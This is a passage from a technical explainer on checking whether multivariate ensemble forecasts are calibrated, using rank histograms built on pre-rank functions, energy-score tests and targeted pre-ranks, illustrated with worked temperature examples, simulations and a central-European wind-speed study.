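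Compared with ECMWF's analyses, the two-day high-altitude wind forecasts were nearly calibrated. Two sets of temperature forecasts and the 12-variable wind forecasts had too many low values in the Box histogram. In these three cases, Baran and Leutbecher found biases about twice as large, relative to the ensemble spread, as in the high-altitude wind forecasts, but no substantial error in the covariances. They needed these separate checks because the histogram showed the miscalibration but not its cause.

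### Why ensembles rarely allow these methods

A conditional PIT value is hard to obtain from an ensemble without assuming a normal distribution. To find the forecast for Birling given 12 °C in Aldham, an analyst could use the members whose Aldham temperature is within half a degree of 12 °C. With the forecast distributions above, that would be about six of 50 members. Conditioning a third town on both temperatures would leave about one member, and conditioning a fourth on all three would probably leave none.

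Smoothing the members into a density has the same difficulty. Dovern and Manner used 5,000 draws for each forecast of just three economic variables, and Knüppel and colleagues warn that such density estimates are unreliable unless there are few variables. Larger samples improve the estimates only slowly, because the space they must cover grows quickly with each added variable.

Fitting a normal distribution avoids this problem but needs more members than variables. With 50 members and 1,000 grid points, the fitted covariance matrix has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance can't be computed. Rainfall is also far from normally distributed, because many values are exactly zero. Forecasters with large ensembles therefore need methods that work directly on the sampled scenarios, such as the tests based on proper scores that Knüppel and colleagues propose.

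## How can a joint forecast be tested when only samples are available?

An analyst who has only an ensemble can reduce the outcome and each member to a single number, then rank the outcome among the members. For temperatures in two towns, this number might be the sum of the two temperatures, or a measure of how far the pair lies from the other pairs. The function that computes the number is called a pre-rank function, and the number is called a pre-rank.

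### A recipe for joint rank histograms

*Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms* (Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz, 2013) uses a general procedure that Gneiting and four co-authors proposed in 2008.

1. Pool the outcome with the M members, which gives M + 1 scenarios.
2. Apply the same pre-rank function to every scenario.
3. Find the rank of the outcome's pre-rank among all M + 1, breaking ties at random.
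4. Repeat this for every case, and draw a histogram of the ranks.

Suppose the outcome in the ensemble copula coupling example is 12 °C in Aldham and 7 °C in Birling. Among the five raw members, it has rank 5 in Aldham and rank 2 in Birling, so neither temperature is outside the ensemble's range. But if the pre-rank is Aldham's temperature minus Birling's, the outcome's pre-rank is 5 and the members' are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the outcome has rank 6, the highest possible.

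Allen and colleagues recommend simple functions of this kind, which measure one chosen feature of a scenario, such as its average, spread or dependence. Most earlier functions compare each scenario with all the others and are meant to summarise the whole vector. The table shows five of them applied to the example.

| Scenario | Aldham (°C) | Birling (°C) | Multivariate rank | Average rank | Band depth | Tree length | Average distance |
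|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 12 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 10.1 | 3.84 |
| Member 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11.8 | 2.90 |
| Member 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8.7 | 5.29 |
| Member 3 | 13 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 9.5 | 5.28 |
| Member 4 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10.9 | 3.17 |
| Member 5 | 11 | 10 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 12.3 | 3.22 |
| Rank of the outcome | | | 2, 3 or 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

None of the five gives the outcome an extreme rank, although the gap between the towns is more than twice as large as in any member.

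### Why the histogram should be flat

Call the outcome x₀ and the members x₁, ..., x_M. The pre-rank of scenario i is

T_i = ρ(x_i; the other M scenarios).

The function ρ must be symmetric in the other scenarios, meaning that their order doesn't affect its value. Reordering the M + 1 scenarios then only reorders the pre-ranks. If the scenarios are exchangeable, the pre-ranks are exchangeable too, and the counting argument for a single variable applies to them. Every rank then has probability 1/(M + 1), regardless of the number of variables or their dependence structure.

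An analyst can easily break the symmetry by accident. Suppose the pre-rank for a single variable with variance 1 is the squared distance from the ensemble mean. Because that mean is calculated from the members but not the outcome, the squared distance averages 1 − 1/M for a member and 1 + 1/M for the outcome. With five members the averages are 0.8 and 1.2, so a perfect ensemble looks too narrow. Measuring distances from the mean of the M members and the outcome together restores the symmetry.

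The same condition applies to any rescaling. If a forecast covers temperature and pressure, the analyst may divide each variable by its standard deviation before calculating distances. Allen and colleagues point out that the means and standard deviations for this step should come either from past data or from the members and the outcome together.

A flat histogram shows calibration only with respect to the chosen pre-rank function. Desobry, Zhalieva and Ben Taieb (2025) train models for this limited form of calibration in *Enforcing Calibration in Multi-Output Probabilistic Regression with Pre-rank Regularization*. They found that neural networks trained on a proper score alone were miscalibrated on 18 datasets with 2 to 16 outputs. Adding a penalty for non-uniform PIT values of a pre-rank improved calibration without making the predictions less accurate.

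### Counting the scenarios below

The multivariate rank extends the idea of counting how many members lie below the outcome. Its pre-rank function is

ρ(x_i) = number of scenarios x_j with x_j ≤ x_i in every variable,

where each scenario counts itself. In the example, only member 2 is colder than the outcome in both towns, so the outcome's pre-rank is 2. Members 1 and 4 have the same pre-rank, so the outcome's rank is 2, 3 or 4 at random.

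With a few variables, the histogram can be read much like a univariate one. If forecasts are too high in every variable, the outcome is below most ensemble members and gets low ranks. Errors in spread produce a U or dome shape. Unlike a univariate histogram, it is also affected by the dependence between variables.

The copula PIT of Ziegel and Gneiting is the continuous form of the multivariate rank. If the forecast is right, H(Y) follows the Kendall distribution instead of a uniform one,

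K(w) = P(H(X) ≤ w),

where X is a random draw from H. The copula PIT is the ordinary PIT value of H(Y) under this distribution:

U = K(H(Y)).

It is therefore uniform if the forecast is right, with the usual randomisation if K has jumps.

For two towns that the forecaster treats as independent, K(w) = w − w ln w. If both outcomes equal their forecast medians, H(Y) is 0.25 and the copula PIT is 0.60. Now suppose the marginal forecasts are right but the two temperatures always rise and fall together. Both towns then have the same PIT value u, so H(Y) = u² and the copula PIT is u²(1 − 2 ln u). The lowest tenth of the copula PIT histogram holds 14% of cases and the highest tenth holds 23%. The histogram is a lopsided U, although both univariate histograms are flat.

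The value of H(Y) depends on which corner of the plane the analyst counts from, so Ziegel and Gneiting also propose directional versions. One example is the forecast probability that Aldham is warmer than its observed temperature and Birling is colder than its own. Different versions can show different faults in the same forecast.

If no formula for K is available, the analyst can draw a large sample from the forecast, calculate H for each draw, and estimate K at any value as the share of draws with H at or below that value. With a small ensemble, this method produces a spike at zero in the histogram. The count for each member includes the member itself, so H is at least 1/M for every member. The count for the outcome includes only the members, so if none lies below it in both variables, its H and copula PIT are exactly zero. With two independent variables and a perfect ensemble, this happens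 in 41% of cases with five members and in 9% with 50. The multivariate rank avoids this spike because it includes the outcome in every count. In the example, the copula PIT is a random number between 0 and 0.2, while the multivariate rank is near the middle of its range. The two histograms become nearly identical as the ensemble grows.

### Why counting fails with many variables

Suppose there are ten independent variables and the forecast is right. A given member is below the outcome in one variable with probability ½, and in all ten with probability

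(½)¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

In about 98% of cases, no member of a 20-member ensemble is below the outcome in every variable. The outcome then has a pre-rank of 1, as do nearly all the members, so a random draw decides the outcome's rank and makes the histogram flat.

The probability is still 1/1,024 when the forecast spread is half or twice what it should be, because a member remains equally likely to be above or below the outcome in each variable. The histogram stays nearly flat even for these badly wrong forecasts. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues saw this with 15 variables and a 19-member ensemble that had half the right spread.

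Correlation between the variables reduces the number of ties, but often not by enough. One test used 50-member ensemble forecasts of 12 successive temperatures at Berlin's Tegel airport, built by combining corrections that ignored the dependence between lead times. On every day, at least half of the temperature curves were tied at a pre-rank of 1.

Adding more draws helps only slowly. With 5,000 draws and ten independent variables, an average of about five draws lie below the outcome in every variable. With 20 independent variables, the average falls to 0.005.

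Knüppel and colleagues make a similar criticism of the copula PIT, arguing that H(Y) is often so close to zero that it barely distinguishes good forecasts from bad ones. This objection is convincing for sampled forecasts, but if H and K both come from formulas, a tiny H(Y) is compared with other tiny numbers, and there are no ties. Ziegel and Gneiting demonstrated the difference with 50 variables whose marginal forecasts were all correct. Multivariate rank histograms based on eight draws gave little sign that some of the copulas were wrong, but copula PIT histograms based on the formulas showed the errors.

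### Averaging the ranks

The average rank never requires one scenario to be below another in every variable. If r_ik is the rank of scenario i in variable k among all M + 1 scenarios, the pre-rank is

ρ(x_i) = (r_i1 + r_i2 + ... + r_id)/d.

The outcome in the example has ranks 5 and 2, so its pre-rank is 3.5. Only members 3 and 5 have higher pre-ranks, so the outcome's rank is 4.

The histogram slopes down if the forecasts are mostly too high and up if they are mostly too low. Opposite biases in different variables can cancel, but separate univariate histograms would show them. A U shape can mean that the forecasts are too narrow, as in the univariate case, or that their correlations are too weak.

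The effect of correlation comes from how much an average varies. Suppose that ten places always have the same standardised temperature, but the forecaster treats them as independent. In a member, high ranks in some places offset low ranks in others. In the outcome, all the places have high ranks together or low ranks together. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues calculate the variances for this extreme case. A member's average rank has variance of about

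[(M + 1)² − 1]/(12d),

while the outcome's is larger by M²(d − 1)/(12d). With 20 members and ten places, the standard deviations are 1.9 and 5.8. The outcome therefore often has the lowest or highest average rank, which gives a U shape. If the forecast correlations are too strong, the members' averages vary more than the outcome's and the histogram is dome-shaped.

In the formula, the outcome's pre-rank depends only on its univariate ranks. The evidence about dependence comes from the members' average ranks, which change when the members' values are shuffled between scenarios.

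### Measuring how central the outcome is

Band depth, which López-Pintado and Romo developed for ordering curves, measures whether a scenario is in the middle of the others or at their edge. For each variable, it counts the pairs of other scenarios that lie on either side of it. If no two values are equal, this is the number above multiplied by the number below, so the pre-rank is

ρ(x_i) = average over k of (M + 1 − r_ik)(r_ik − 1).

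In the example, one member is warmer than the outcome in Aldham and four are colder, which makes 1 × 4 = 4 pairs. In Birling four are warmer and one is colder, which also makes 4 pairs, so the average is 4. Members 2 and 3 have depth zero because they are at the extremes in both towns. Rainfall needs a longer version of the formula that allows for ties.

A low rank now means that the outcome is unusual, in any direction. A histogram with too many low ranks may come from forecasts that are too narrow, too high or too low. Too many high ranks mean that outcomes fall near the centre of the ensemble too often, so the forecasts are too wide. A slope in a univariate histogram indicates bias, so someone who reads this histogram the same way could mistake an error in spread for bias.

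Minimum spanning trees measure centrality by distance. A spanning tree joins a set of points without forming any loops, and the minimum spanning tree is the one with the shortest total length. Smith and Hansen (2004), in *Extending the Limits of Ensemble Forecast Verification with the Minimum Spanning Tree*, compare the tree of the M members with the M trees in which the outcome replaces one member. The pre-rank of a scenario is thus the length of the tree that leaves it out:

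ρ(x_i) = length of the minimum spanning tree of the other M scenarios.

In the example, the shortest tree without the outcome joins member 1 to 4, 4 to 5, 5 to 3 and 4 to 2. Its length is 1.41 + 2.24 + 2.83 + 3.61 = 10.1. Leaving out member 2 or member 3 instead, which are both far from the rest, gives a shorter tree, so the outcome has rank 3.

An outcome far from the ensemble makes every tree that includes it long, so the tree without it is the shortest and the outcome gets rank 1. As with band depth, an excess of low ranks can come from a bias or from too little spread. Wilks (2004), in *The minimum spanning tree (MST) histogram as a verification tool*, notes this ambiguity and adds that variables with small variances have little effect on the tree. For example, expressing pressure in pascals instead of hectopascals makes its differences 100 times larger and could leave temperature with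 almost no influence. Wilks proposes removing biases and scaling the variables before building the trees.

An extreme case again shows how both functions reveal correlation errors. Many places share the same standardised temperature t, but the forecaster treats them as independent. Warm and cold places balance out in every member, so the members are all about equally far from the centre. The outcome is closer to the centre than every member when t lies between −1 and 1, which happens on 68% of days, and further away on the other 32%. The tree histogram therefore has most cases in the highest rank and the rest in the lowest. Band depth gives a similar U shape with a more even split of 58% and 42%, because it uses ranks instead of distances.

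Minimum spanning trees require only the distances between scenarios, so they work even when variables far outnumber members. Smith and Hansen applied the method to 196 ECMWF forecasts of Northern Hemisphere pressure patterns, with 51 members and 69,173 dimensions. A rank histogram for a single location gave no clear evidence against the ensemble. The tree histogram showed that the ensemble was already unreliable 24 hours ahead, when at least one bar held more than 30% of cases instead of the expected share of about 2%. By day ten, too many cases fell in the lowest ranks, which means the outcome tended to be far from the members.

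With so many dimensions, the choice of distance matters a great deal, and some miscalibration is almost certain. Smith and Hansen warn that an imperfect weather model should not be expected to give a perfectly flat histogram, and that tuning a model to get one could do harm. They also warn that converting observations into model variables can bring the outcome artificially close to the ensemble members.

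All centre-outward functions confuse some types of error with others. *On evaluation of ensemble forecast calibration using the concept of data depth* proposes adding a depth-versus-depth plot, which shows each point's depth within one sample against its depth within another. If the two samples come from the same distribution, the points lie near the diagonal.

### Comparing realised and expected scores

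Knüppel and colleagues treat pre-rank functions and the tests of the previous section as versions of one method. The method is to choose a function g that reduces the forecast F and the outcome Y to a number, and then compare g(F, Y) with the values of g(F, X) for random draws X from F. One can calculate a PIT value from these values or compare g(F, Y) with their average.

They argue that g should be a proper scoring rule S. The PIT value is then

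U = P(S(F, X) ≤ S(F, Y)),

the forecast probability of a score no worse than the one that occurred. With the logarithmic score, −ln f(Y), this equals the Box ordinate transform in its 1 − B form, so they call the method a generalised Box transform. But that score needs a density. The energy score does not:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance and X and X′ are independent draws from F. The last term is the same for every y, so the ranking depends only on the average distance from y to the forecast draws.

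To estimate U, they draw two samples from the forecast, each with 5,000 draws in their applications. They calculate the average distance from the outcome to the draws in the first sample, then calculate the same average for each draw in the second sample. The estimate of U is the share of draws in the second sample whose average is no larger than the outcome's.

The main arguments for the energy score are practical. It works on samples in high dimensions, it doesn't depend on the order of the variables, and its histogram is easy to interpret. If the histogram rises from left to right, the realised scores are worse than the forecaster expected, so the forecasts are overconfident. If it falls, the forecasts are underconfident.

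A strictly proper score is sensitive to every feature of a forecast, as they also argue, but only in a limited sense. Strict propriety guarantees that the true distribution has the best expected score, but a wrong correlation may worsen the score only slightly. The energy score, for example, responds only weakly to dependence between variables.

The simpler comparison, which they call the entropy test, uses the difference between the realised and expected scores. For the energy score, this is

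D = E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖.

If the forecasts are calibrated, D averages zero. The analyst tests this with a t-test whose standard error allows for autocorrelation. Suppose the forecasts are normal with the right means, but every variance and covariance is v times its true value. The average distance from the outcome to a draw is then √(1 + v)·c, and the average distance between two draws is √(2v)·c, where c depends on the true covariances. If v = 0.5, these distances are 1.22c and c, so D averages 0.22c, which shows that the forecasts are overconfident.

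The entropy test uses only an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, the economic model with constant parameters understated uncertainty before the mid-1980s and mostly overstated it later. For its current-quarter forecasts, the energy-score PIT test gave a p-value of 0.04%, while the entropy test gave 5% with the energy score and 89% with the logarithmic score.

Plotting D over time can show changes that the average hides. For the model with changing parameters, D based on the logarithmic score jumped in the second quarter of 2020, when American output fell at an annual rate of 38%. The next few values were among the lowest in the sample, because the shock had made the model's forecasts far too wide.

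The table summarises what the histograms of the different pre-ranks usually mean. The first row applies to the multivariate rank and copula PIT only when there are few variables.

| Pre-rank | More low values | More high values | U shape | Dome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank, multivariate rank, copula PIT | Forecasts too high | Forecasts too low | Too narrow, or correlations too weak | Too wide, or correlations too strong |
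| Band depth | Too narrow, or biased in either direction | Too wide | Correlations too weak | Correlations too strong |
| Minimum spanning tree | Too narrow, biased, or correlations too strong | Too wide, or correlations too weak | No standard reading | No standard reading |
| Energy score | Too wide | Too narrow, or biased in either direction | Correlations too weak, or uncertainty varies too little between cases | Correlations too strong, or uncertainty varies too much between cases |

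The energy score has its slopes the opposite way round from band depth because a low score means that the outcome is central.

### Energy scores from a small ensemble

Allen and colleagues found that energy-score histograms rose from left to right for almost every error they simulated, because the outcome tended to have a higher score than the ensemble members. They drew 20-member ensembles for ten variables, with means, variances or correlations that were too high or too low. They concluded that the histograms could not distinguish between types of error, although tests based on them might still be powerful.

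The scoring method the paper describes explains much of this result. The paper's general definition of a pre-rank is symmetric, but its simulation compares the ensemble's score when the outcome occurs with its score when each member occurs. Each member is therefore scored against an ensemble that contains it, so its average distance to the ensemble includes a zero distance to itself, which the outcome's average lacks.

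With two ensemble members and two or more continuous variables, the outcome almost always has the highest rank, even if the forecast is perfect. Each member's average distance to the ensemble, including its zero distance to itself, is half the distance between the two members. The outcome's average distance is half the sum of its distances to both members. By the triangle inequality, the outcome's average can't be smaller than the members', and with two or more continuous variables it is almost always larger.

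In an ensemble of M members, a member's zero distance to itself lowers its average distance by a fraction 1/M, so it matters less in larger ensembles. For a perfect forecast of ten independent standard normal variables, two scenarios are on average 4.4 apart, so with 20 members the reduction is 0.22. This is enough to make the histogram slope clearly, because the average distances vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of only about 0.5. With 100 variables, the reduction would be 0.7, while the standard deviation would stay about the same.

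Including the zero can also hide a real error. In one of the simulations, the forecast variance was 25% too high. By the formula above, the average distance is 1.50c from the outcome to a member and 1.58c between two members, and this difference should reveal that the forecasts are too wide. But including the zero lowers a member's average by a twentieth, from 1.58c to 1.50c, so on average the difference disappears.

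The entropy test has the same weakness. In the five-member example, the outcome's average distance to the members is 3.84. The average distance between two different members is 4.01, so D is −0.17. If the average also includes each member's distance to itself, it falls to 3.21 and D becomes +0.63. A D of −0.17 suggests that the outcome is slightly more central than expected, while +0.63 suggests that the forecast is overconfident.

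Knüppel and colleagues largely avoid the problem by measuring distances to a separate sample, which contains neither the outcome nor the draws they compare it with. They mention a single-sample version that performed similarly in their simulations, but with 5,000 draws, a draw's zero distance to itself changes its average distance by only one part in 5,000. Their evidence therefore doesn't justify using that version on an ensemble of 20 or 50 members.

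For such ensembles, Allen and colleagues suggest treating the outcome as an additional member. Each scenario's pre-rank is then its average distance to all the others, as in the last column of the first table. This function is symmetric, so the histogram is exactly flat for a calibrated ensemble of any size. Splitting the ensemble in two also works, but with 50 members it leaves only 25 to rank the outcome against. Neither method can distinguish a bias from a lack of spread, because both errors place the outcome further from the members than it should be.

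## Which kinds of error does each multivariate histogram detect?

Allen and colleagues recommend simple pre-ranks that each measure one feature of a scenario, which makes their histograms easier to interpret than those of the older functions. Each pre-rank depends on only one scenario at a time, so it is calculated the same way for the outcome and the ensemble members.

### Six features to rank

Let a scenario have the values x₁, ..., x_d. The *location* pre-rank is their average, x̄. The *scale* pre-rank is their variance around that average:

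s² = [(x₁ − x̄)² + ... + (x_d − x̄)²]/d.

The *dependence* pre-rank uses a variogram, γ(h), which is half the average squared difference between values h steps apart. It is

−γ(h)/s².

Because of the minus sign, high values indicate strong dependence. If the outcome usually ranks high, neighbouring values are closer to each other in the outcome than in the ensemble members, so the forecast dependence is too weak.

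The *threshold-exceedance* pre-rank is the share of values above a chosen threshold, such as the fraction of a region with more than 10 mm of rain. The table compares two forecasts of noon temperature on four successive days.

| Feature | 9, 10, 12, 13 °C | 9, 13, 10, 12 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 11 | 11 |
| Scale | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Share above 11.5 °C | 50% | 50% |
| Variogram, one day apart | 1.0 | 4.8 |
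| Dependence | −0.4 | −1.9 |

Only the dependence pre-rank distinguishes the steady warming from the zigzag. It needs at least three variables, because with two, γ(1)/s² always equals 2 and every scenario gets the same pre-rank.

The *isotropy* pre-rank applies to maps. It measures whether the variogram is the same in different directions:

−{[(γ_E − γ_N)/(γ_E + γ_N)]² + [(γ₁ − γ₂)/(γ₁ + γ₂)]²}.

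Here γ_E and γ_N are the variograms along the grid's east-west and north-south axes, and γ₁ and γ₂ are those along its diagonals. The result is zero when the two variograms in each pair are equal. If γ_N is three times γ_E, the first term is 0.25.

Laajil and colleagues add a *principal-component* pre-rank. They draw a sample from the forecast, find the direction in which the sample varies most, and measure how far each scenario lies along that direction. They can repeat this for the direction with the next most variation, and so on. For two towns with equal forecast variances and a positive forecast correlation, the first direction corresponds to the sum of the temperatures and the second to their difference.

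Calculating these directions from a small ensemble and then ranking the outcome among the same members makes a perfect ensemble look too wide. With 20 members and ten independent variables, the members vary about two and a half times as much along their own first direction as a new draw would. Including the outcome when calculating the directions, or calculating them from a separate sample, avoids this.

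### Ten variables and six known errors

Allen and colleagues tested the histograms on simulated forecasts of a sequence of ten normal variables. Each variable has a true variance of 1, and the true correlation between variables k steps apart is exp(−k/τ) with τ = 1, so neighbours have a correlation of 0.37. Each of the 10,000 cases has a 20-member ensemble with one of six errors: a mean 0.5 too low or too high, a variance of 0.85 or 1.25, or a τ of 0.5 or 2, which gives neighbours a correlation of 0.14 or 0.61.

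The location histogram clearly distinguished forecasts that were too low from those that were too high, the scale histogram distinguished the two variance errors, and the dependence histogram distinguished the two correlation errors. Biases left the scale and dependence histograms flat, and variance errors left the dependence histogram flat. But variance and correlation errors also slightly affected the location histogram.

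The formulas for normal distributions explain this overlap. The table shows the percentage of cases in the lowest and highest tenths of each histogram, using the full forecast distribution instead of 20 members. The last column compares the average scale of a forecast scenario with that of an outcome.

| Forecast error | One variable | Location | Forecast scale ÷ true scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.5 too low | 4 and 22 | 1 and 44 | 1.00 |
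| Variance 0.85 | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 | 0.85 |
| Variance 1.25 | 8 and 8 | 8 and 8 | 1.25 |
| Correlation too weak (τ = 0.5) | 10 and 10 | 15 and 15 | 1.09 |
| Correlation too strong (τ = 2) | 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 | 0.83 |

A bias shared by all the variables is much easier to see in their average than in any one of them, because averaging reduces the random variation and leaves the bias unchanged. A variance 15% too low and a correlation that is too strong look alike in the scale histogram, since both make the values within a scenario too similar. But the location histogram is U-shaped when the variance is too low and dome-shaped when the correlation is too strong.

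Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen had earlier compared four of the older pre-ranks using 50-member ensemble forecasts of ten successive values. The true correlation between neighbouring values was 0.72. When the forecast correlation was 0.51, the average-rank and band-depth histograms were U-shaped and the spanning-tree histogram had too many high ranks. When it was 0.82, the first two were dome-shaped and the spanning-tree histogram had too many low ranks. The multivariate rank histogram showed the errors only in its highest ranks. Their figure swaps the labels of the two cases, so the weaker correlation is marked as too strong.

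Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen found that the average rank reacted to errors of spread much as a univariate histogram does, whereas Allen and colleagues call it insensitive to them. Most of this apparent disagreement is due to the size of the errors tested. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen used forecast standard deviations of 0.85 and 1.25, while Allen and colleagues used variances of 0.85 and 1.25, which are standard deviations of 0.92 and 1.12. For independent variables, a forecast standard deviation of 0.92 puts only about 11% of cases in each outer tenth of an average-rank histogram, compared with 10% for a calibrated forecast.

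None of the older pre-ranks could tell errors of mean, spread and correlation apart. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen therefore advise using several together, as Wilks did in a 2017 comparison.

### Maps with 900 grid points

Allen and colleagues repeated the exercise on simulated maps of 30 by 30 points, and added an error in how correlation depends on direction. In one version, they stretched vertical distances by a quarter in the forecasts but not the outcomes, which lowered the forecast correlation between vertical neighbours from 0.37 to 0.29. In another, they stretched only the outcomes. Only the isotropy histogram detected either error, and it did not detect any other kind.

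When τ is 0.5 instead of 1, the forecast average over the map has only about a third of the right variance, which should put about 23% of cases in each outer tenth of the location histogram. The paper's description of this histogram as largely insensitive to all the errors is therefore hard to accept.

They also call the threshold histogram, with a threshold of 1, insensitive to the spread. But a forecast variance of 0.85 gives each point a 13.9% chance of exceeding 1, when the true chance is 15.9%. This error should produce a visible slope, because the share of a map above the threshold varies by only two or three percentage points from case to case. The table below combines the results of the simulations but uses the calculations for these two points.

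| Pre-rank | Bias | Wrong spread | Wrong correlation | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multivariate rank | Slope | Little or none with ten variables | Highest ranks only | None |
| Average rank | Slope | Weak U or dome | U or dome | None |
| Band depth | Same slope for both signs | Slope | U or dome | None |
| Location | Slope | U or dome | U or dome | None |
| Scale | None | Slope | Slope | None |
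| Dependence | None | None | Slope | None |
| Threshold exceedance | Slope | Slope, U or dome, depending on the threshold | U or dome, often lopsided | None |
| Isotropy | None | None | None | Slope |

"None" for bias applies only if the bias is the same everywhere. If a forecast is too warm in the north and too cold in the south, the scale histogram will also show the bias.

### When spread and correlation errors cancel

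Suppose d normal variables have the same mean, the same variance σ², and the same correlation ρ between every pair. Each variable is then the sum of a part shared by all of them, with variance σ²ρ, and an independent part of its own, with variance σ²(1 − ρ).

The common part drops out when we subtract the average, so the distribution of the scale pre-rank depends only on

a = σ²(1 − ρ).

The average of the variables has variance b/d, where

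b = σ²[1 + (d − 1)ρ],

so the location histogram depends only on b when the mean is right. A forecaster can get a or b right while getting both σ² and ρ wrong. The table gives two such forecasts for ten variables with a true variance of 1 and a true correlation of 0.5, for which a = 0.5 and b = 5.5.

| Forecast variance and correlation | a | b | Location histogram | Scale histogram | Each variable's histogram |
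|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 23% in each outer tenth | Flat | 16% in each outer tenth |
| 2 and 0.194 | 1.61 | 5.5 | Flat | 86% in the lowest tenth | 3.5% in each outer tenth |

In the first forecast, the low variance brings the values in a scenario closer together, and the weak correlation spreads them apart by the same amount. In the second, the high variance makes the average too uncertain, and the weak correlation reduces that uncertainty.

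Reading the two histograms together separates the errors, because a and b determine the variance and correlation:

σ² = [(d − 1)a + b]/d and ρ = 1 − a/σ².

If both histograms are flat, the variance and correlation must be right. A univariate histogram and either of the other two would also be enough.

The dependence histogram cannot detect a wrong correlation in this case. In the ratio γ(h)/s², the common part cancels from every difference and the size of the individual parts cancels between numerator and denominator, so the histogram is flat whatever correlation the forecaster assumes. It can only detect errors in how correlation changes with distance, as in the simulations, where neighbours were more strongly correlated than distant variables.

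### Can a 10% error in correlation length be seen?

The scale of a weather pattern is hard to judge from a map. In *Beyond Univariate Calibration*, Jacobson, Kleiber and colleagues tested whether the threshold-exceedance histogram can reveal patterns that are slightly too fine or too coarse. They simulated maps of about 40,000 points with 11-member ensembles, keeping every univariate forecast calibrated. The ensemble's correlation length, which sets how far correlations extend, ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times the true length. They simulated 5,000 cases for each combination of settings.

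With the threshold at the median, the histogram was clearly U-shaped when the correlation length was half the correct value and clearly dome-shaped when it was 50% too long. Errors of 10% were still visible in the histograms, although most people could not spot them in the maps.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the forecast values are independent across a large map but the real values always rise and fall together. About half the map exceeds the median in every ensemble member, while either all or none of it does in the outcome, so the outcome always has the lowest or highest rank. If the threshold is the 95th percentile instead of the median, the outcome has the lowest rank 95% of the time and the highest rank 5% of the time. A high threshold therefore makes the U-shaped histogram lopsided, which someone might mistake for a bias.

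Very high thresholds are less useful. Above about three standard deviations, many maps have no exceedances and so tie with one another, and breaking the ties at random flattens the histogram. Jacobson and colleagues discard the cases in which every member ties with the outcome, because these contain no information, but partial ties remain. They recommend moderate thresholds for diagnosis.

They also warn that a lack of spread can cancel correlations that are too strong and leave this histogram flat. They advise checking each location first, then using several thresholds.

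Their test on real forecasts shows the value of that advice. They used a statistical method that adds fine detail to convert three-day rainfall forecasts for the south-eastern United States from a grid of about 0.5° to one of about 0.125°. In July the univariate histogram was fairly good, but the threshold histograms were clearly U-shaped at 5, 10 and 20 mm, which suggests that the method added too much small-scale variation in the season of local thunderstorms. At high thresholds the histograms leaned the opposite way from what this error alone would produce. Jacobson and colleagues attribute this to the forecasts also being too dry.

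### Which tests have the most power?

A histogram that is easy to interpret isn't necessarily the best basis for a formal test. Knüppel and colleagues compared several tests in simulations where the forecaster assumed normal variables with variance 1 and correlations of 0.5. The table gives the percentage of wrong forecasts that each test rejected at the 5% level with 200 cases. "Given the rest" is the Dovern and Manner statistic that conditions each variable on all the others.

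| Truth | Variables | Average rank | Energy score, PIT | Energy score, entropy | Log score, PIT | Log score, entropy | Given the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1.1 | 2 | 14 | 45 | 65 | 51 | 71 | 44 |
| Standard deviation 1.1 | 10 | 11 | 93 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Correlation 0.4 | 2 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 17 |
| Correlation 0.4 | 10 | 47 | 58 | 8 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
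| Heavy tails, same covariances | 2 | 14 | 39 | 11 | 47 | 7 | 39 |
| Heavy tails, same covariances | 10 | 14 | 100 | 14 | 100 | 6 | 100 |

More variables make most of the tests stronger, but the average rank gains nothing from them when the spread is wrong. If v is the variance of one PIT value and r is the correlation between two of them, the variance of their average is

v[r + (1 − r)/d].

An error in spread changes v by about 11% here and leaves r almost unchanged, so the variance of the average also changes by about 11%, regardless of the number of variables. An error in correlation changes r, which affects the variance of the average more as d grows. For this error, the rejection rate of the average rank rises from 11% with two variables to 61% with 50.

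The entropy tests, which compare the average realised score with the average expected score, also miss some errors. The energy score depends on distances between vectors, and the average squared distance between two independent vectors depends on their variances but not on their correlations. The energy-score entropy test therefore rejected forecasts with the wrong correlation only 11% of the time even with 50 variables, whereas the PIT test based on the same score rejected them every time. The log-score entropy test missed the heavy tails because the expected log score of a normal forecast depends only on the means and covariances of the outcomes, which the forecast matched.

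Only the average-rank and energy-score tests suit an ensemble, but their results come from 5,000 draws per forecast, far more than a weather ensemble has.

### Wind speeds over central Europe

Allen and colleagues applied the targeted histograms to five-day ECMWF forecasts of wind speed at 1,056 grid points in central Europe. They had 20 years of 11-member forecasts, and they fitted the post-processing to the first 15 years and tested it on the last five, which contain 1,045 cases. They used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, as the outcome.

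At each grid point, a distribution replaced the ensemble, with its centre depending on the ensemble mean and its spread on the ensemble standard deviation. The quantiles of these distributions formed two sets of maps. Ensemble copula coupling arranged the quantiles in the order of the raw members, and the Schaake shuffle used the order of 11 randomly chosen past days.

| Histogram | Raw ensemble | Ensemble copula coupling | Schaake shuffle |
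|---|---|---|---|
| Each grid point | Slightly too narrow | Nearly flat | Nearly flat |
| Band depth | Not flat | Much closer to flat | Much closer to flat |
| Location and scale | Roughly flat | Roughly flat | Roughly flat |
| Dependence between neighbours | Much too weak | Much too weak | Too weak, but less so |
| Isotropy | Too similar in all directions | Too similar in all directions | Too similar in all directions |

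Post-processing corrected the errors shown in the univariate histograms but not the dependence errors. Ensemble copula coupling could not have removed the dependence errors, because it copies the order of the raw members. An analyst who drew only the univariate and band-depth histograms would probably have concluded that post-processing had solved the problem.

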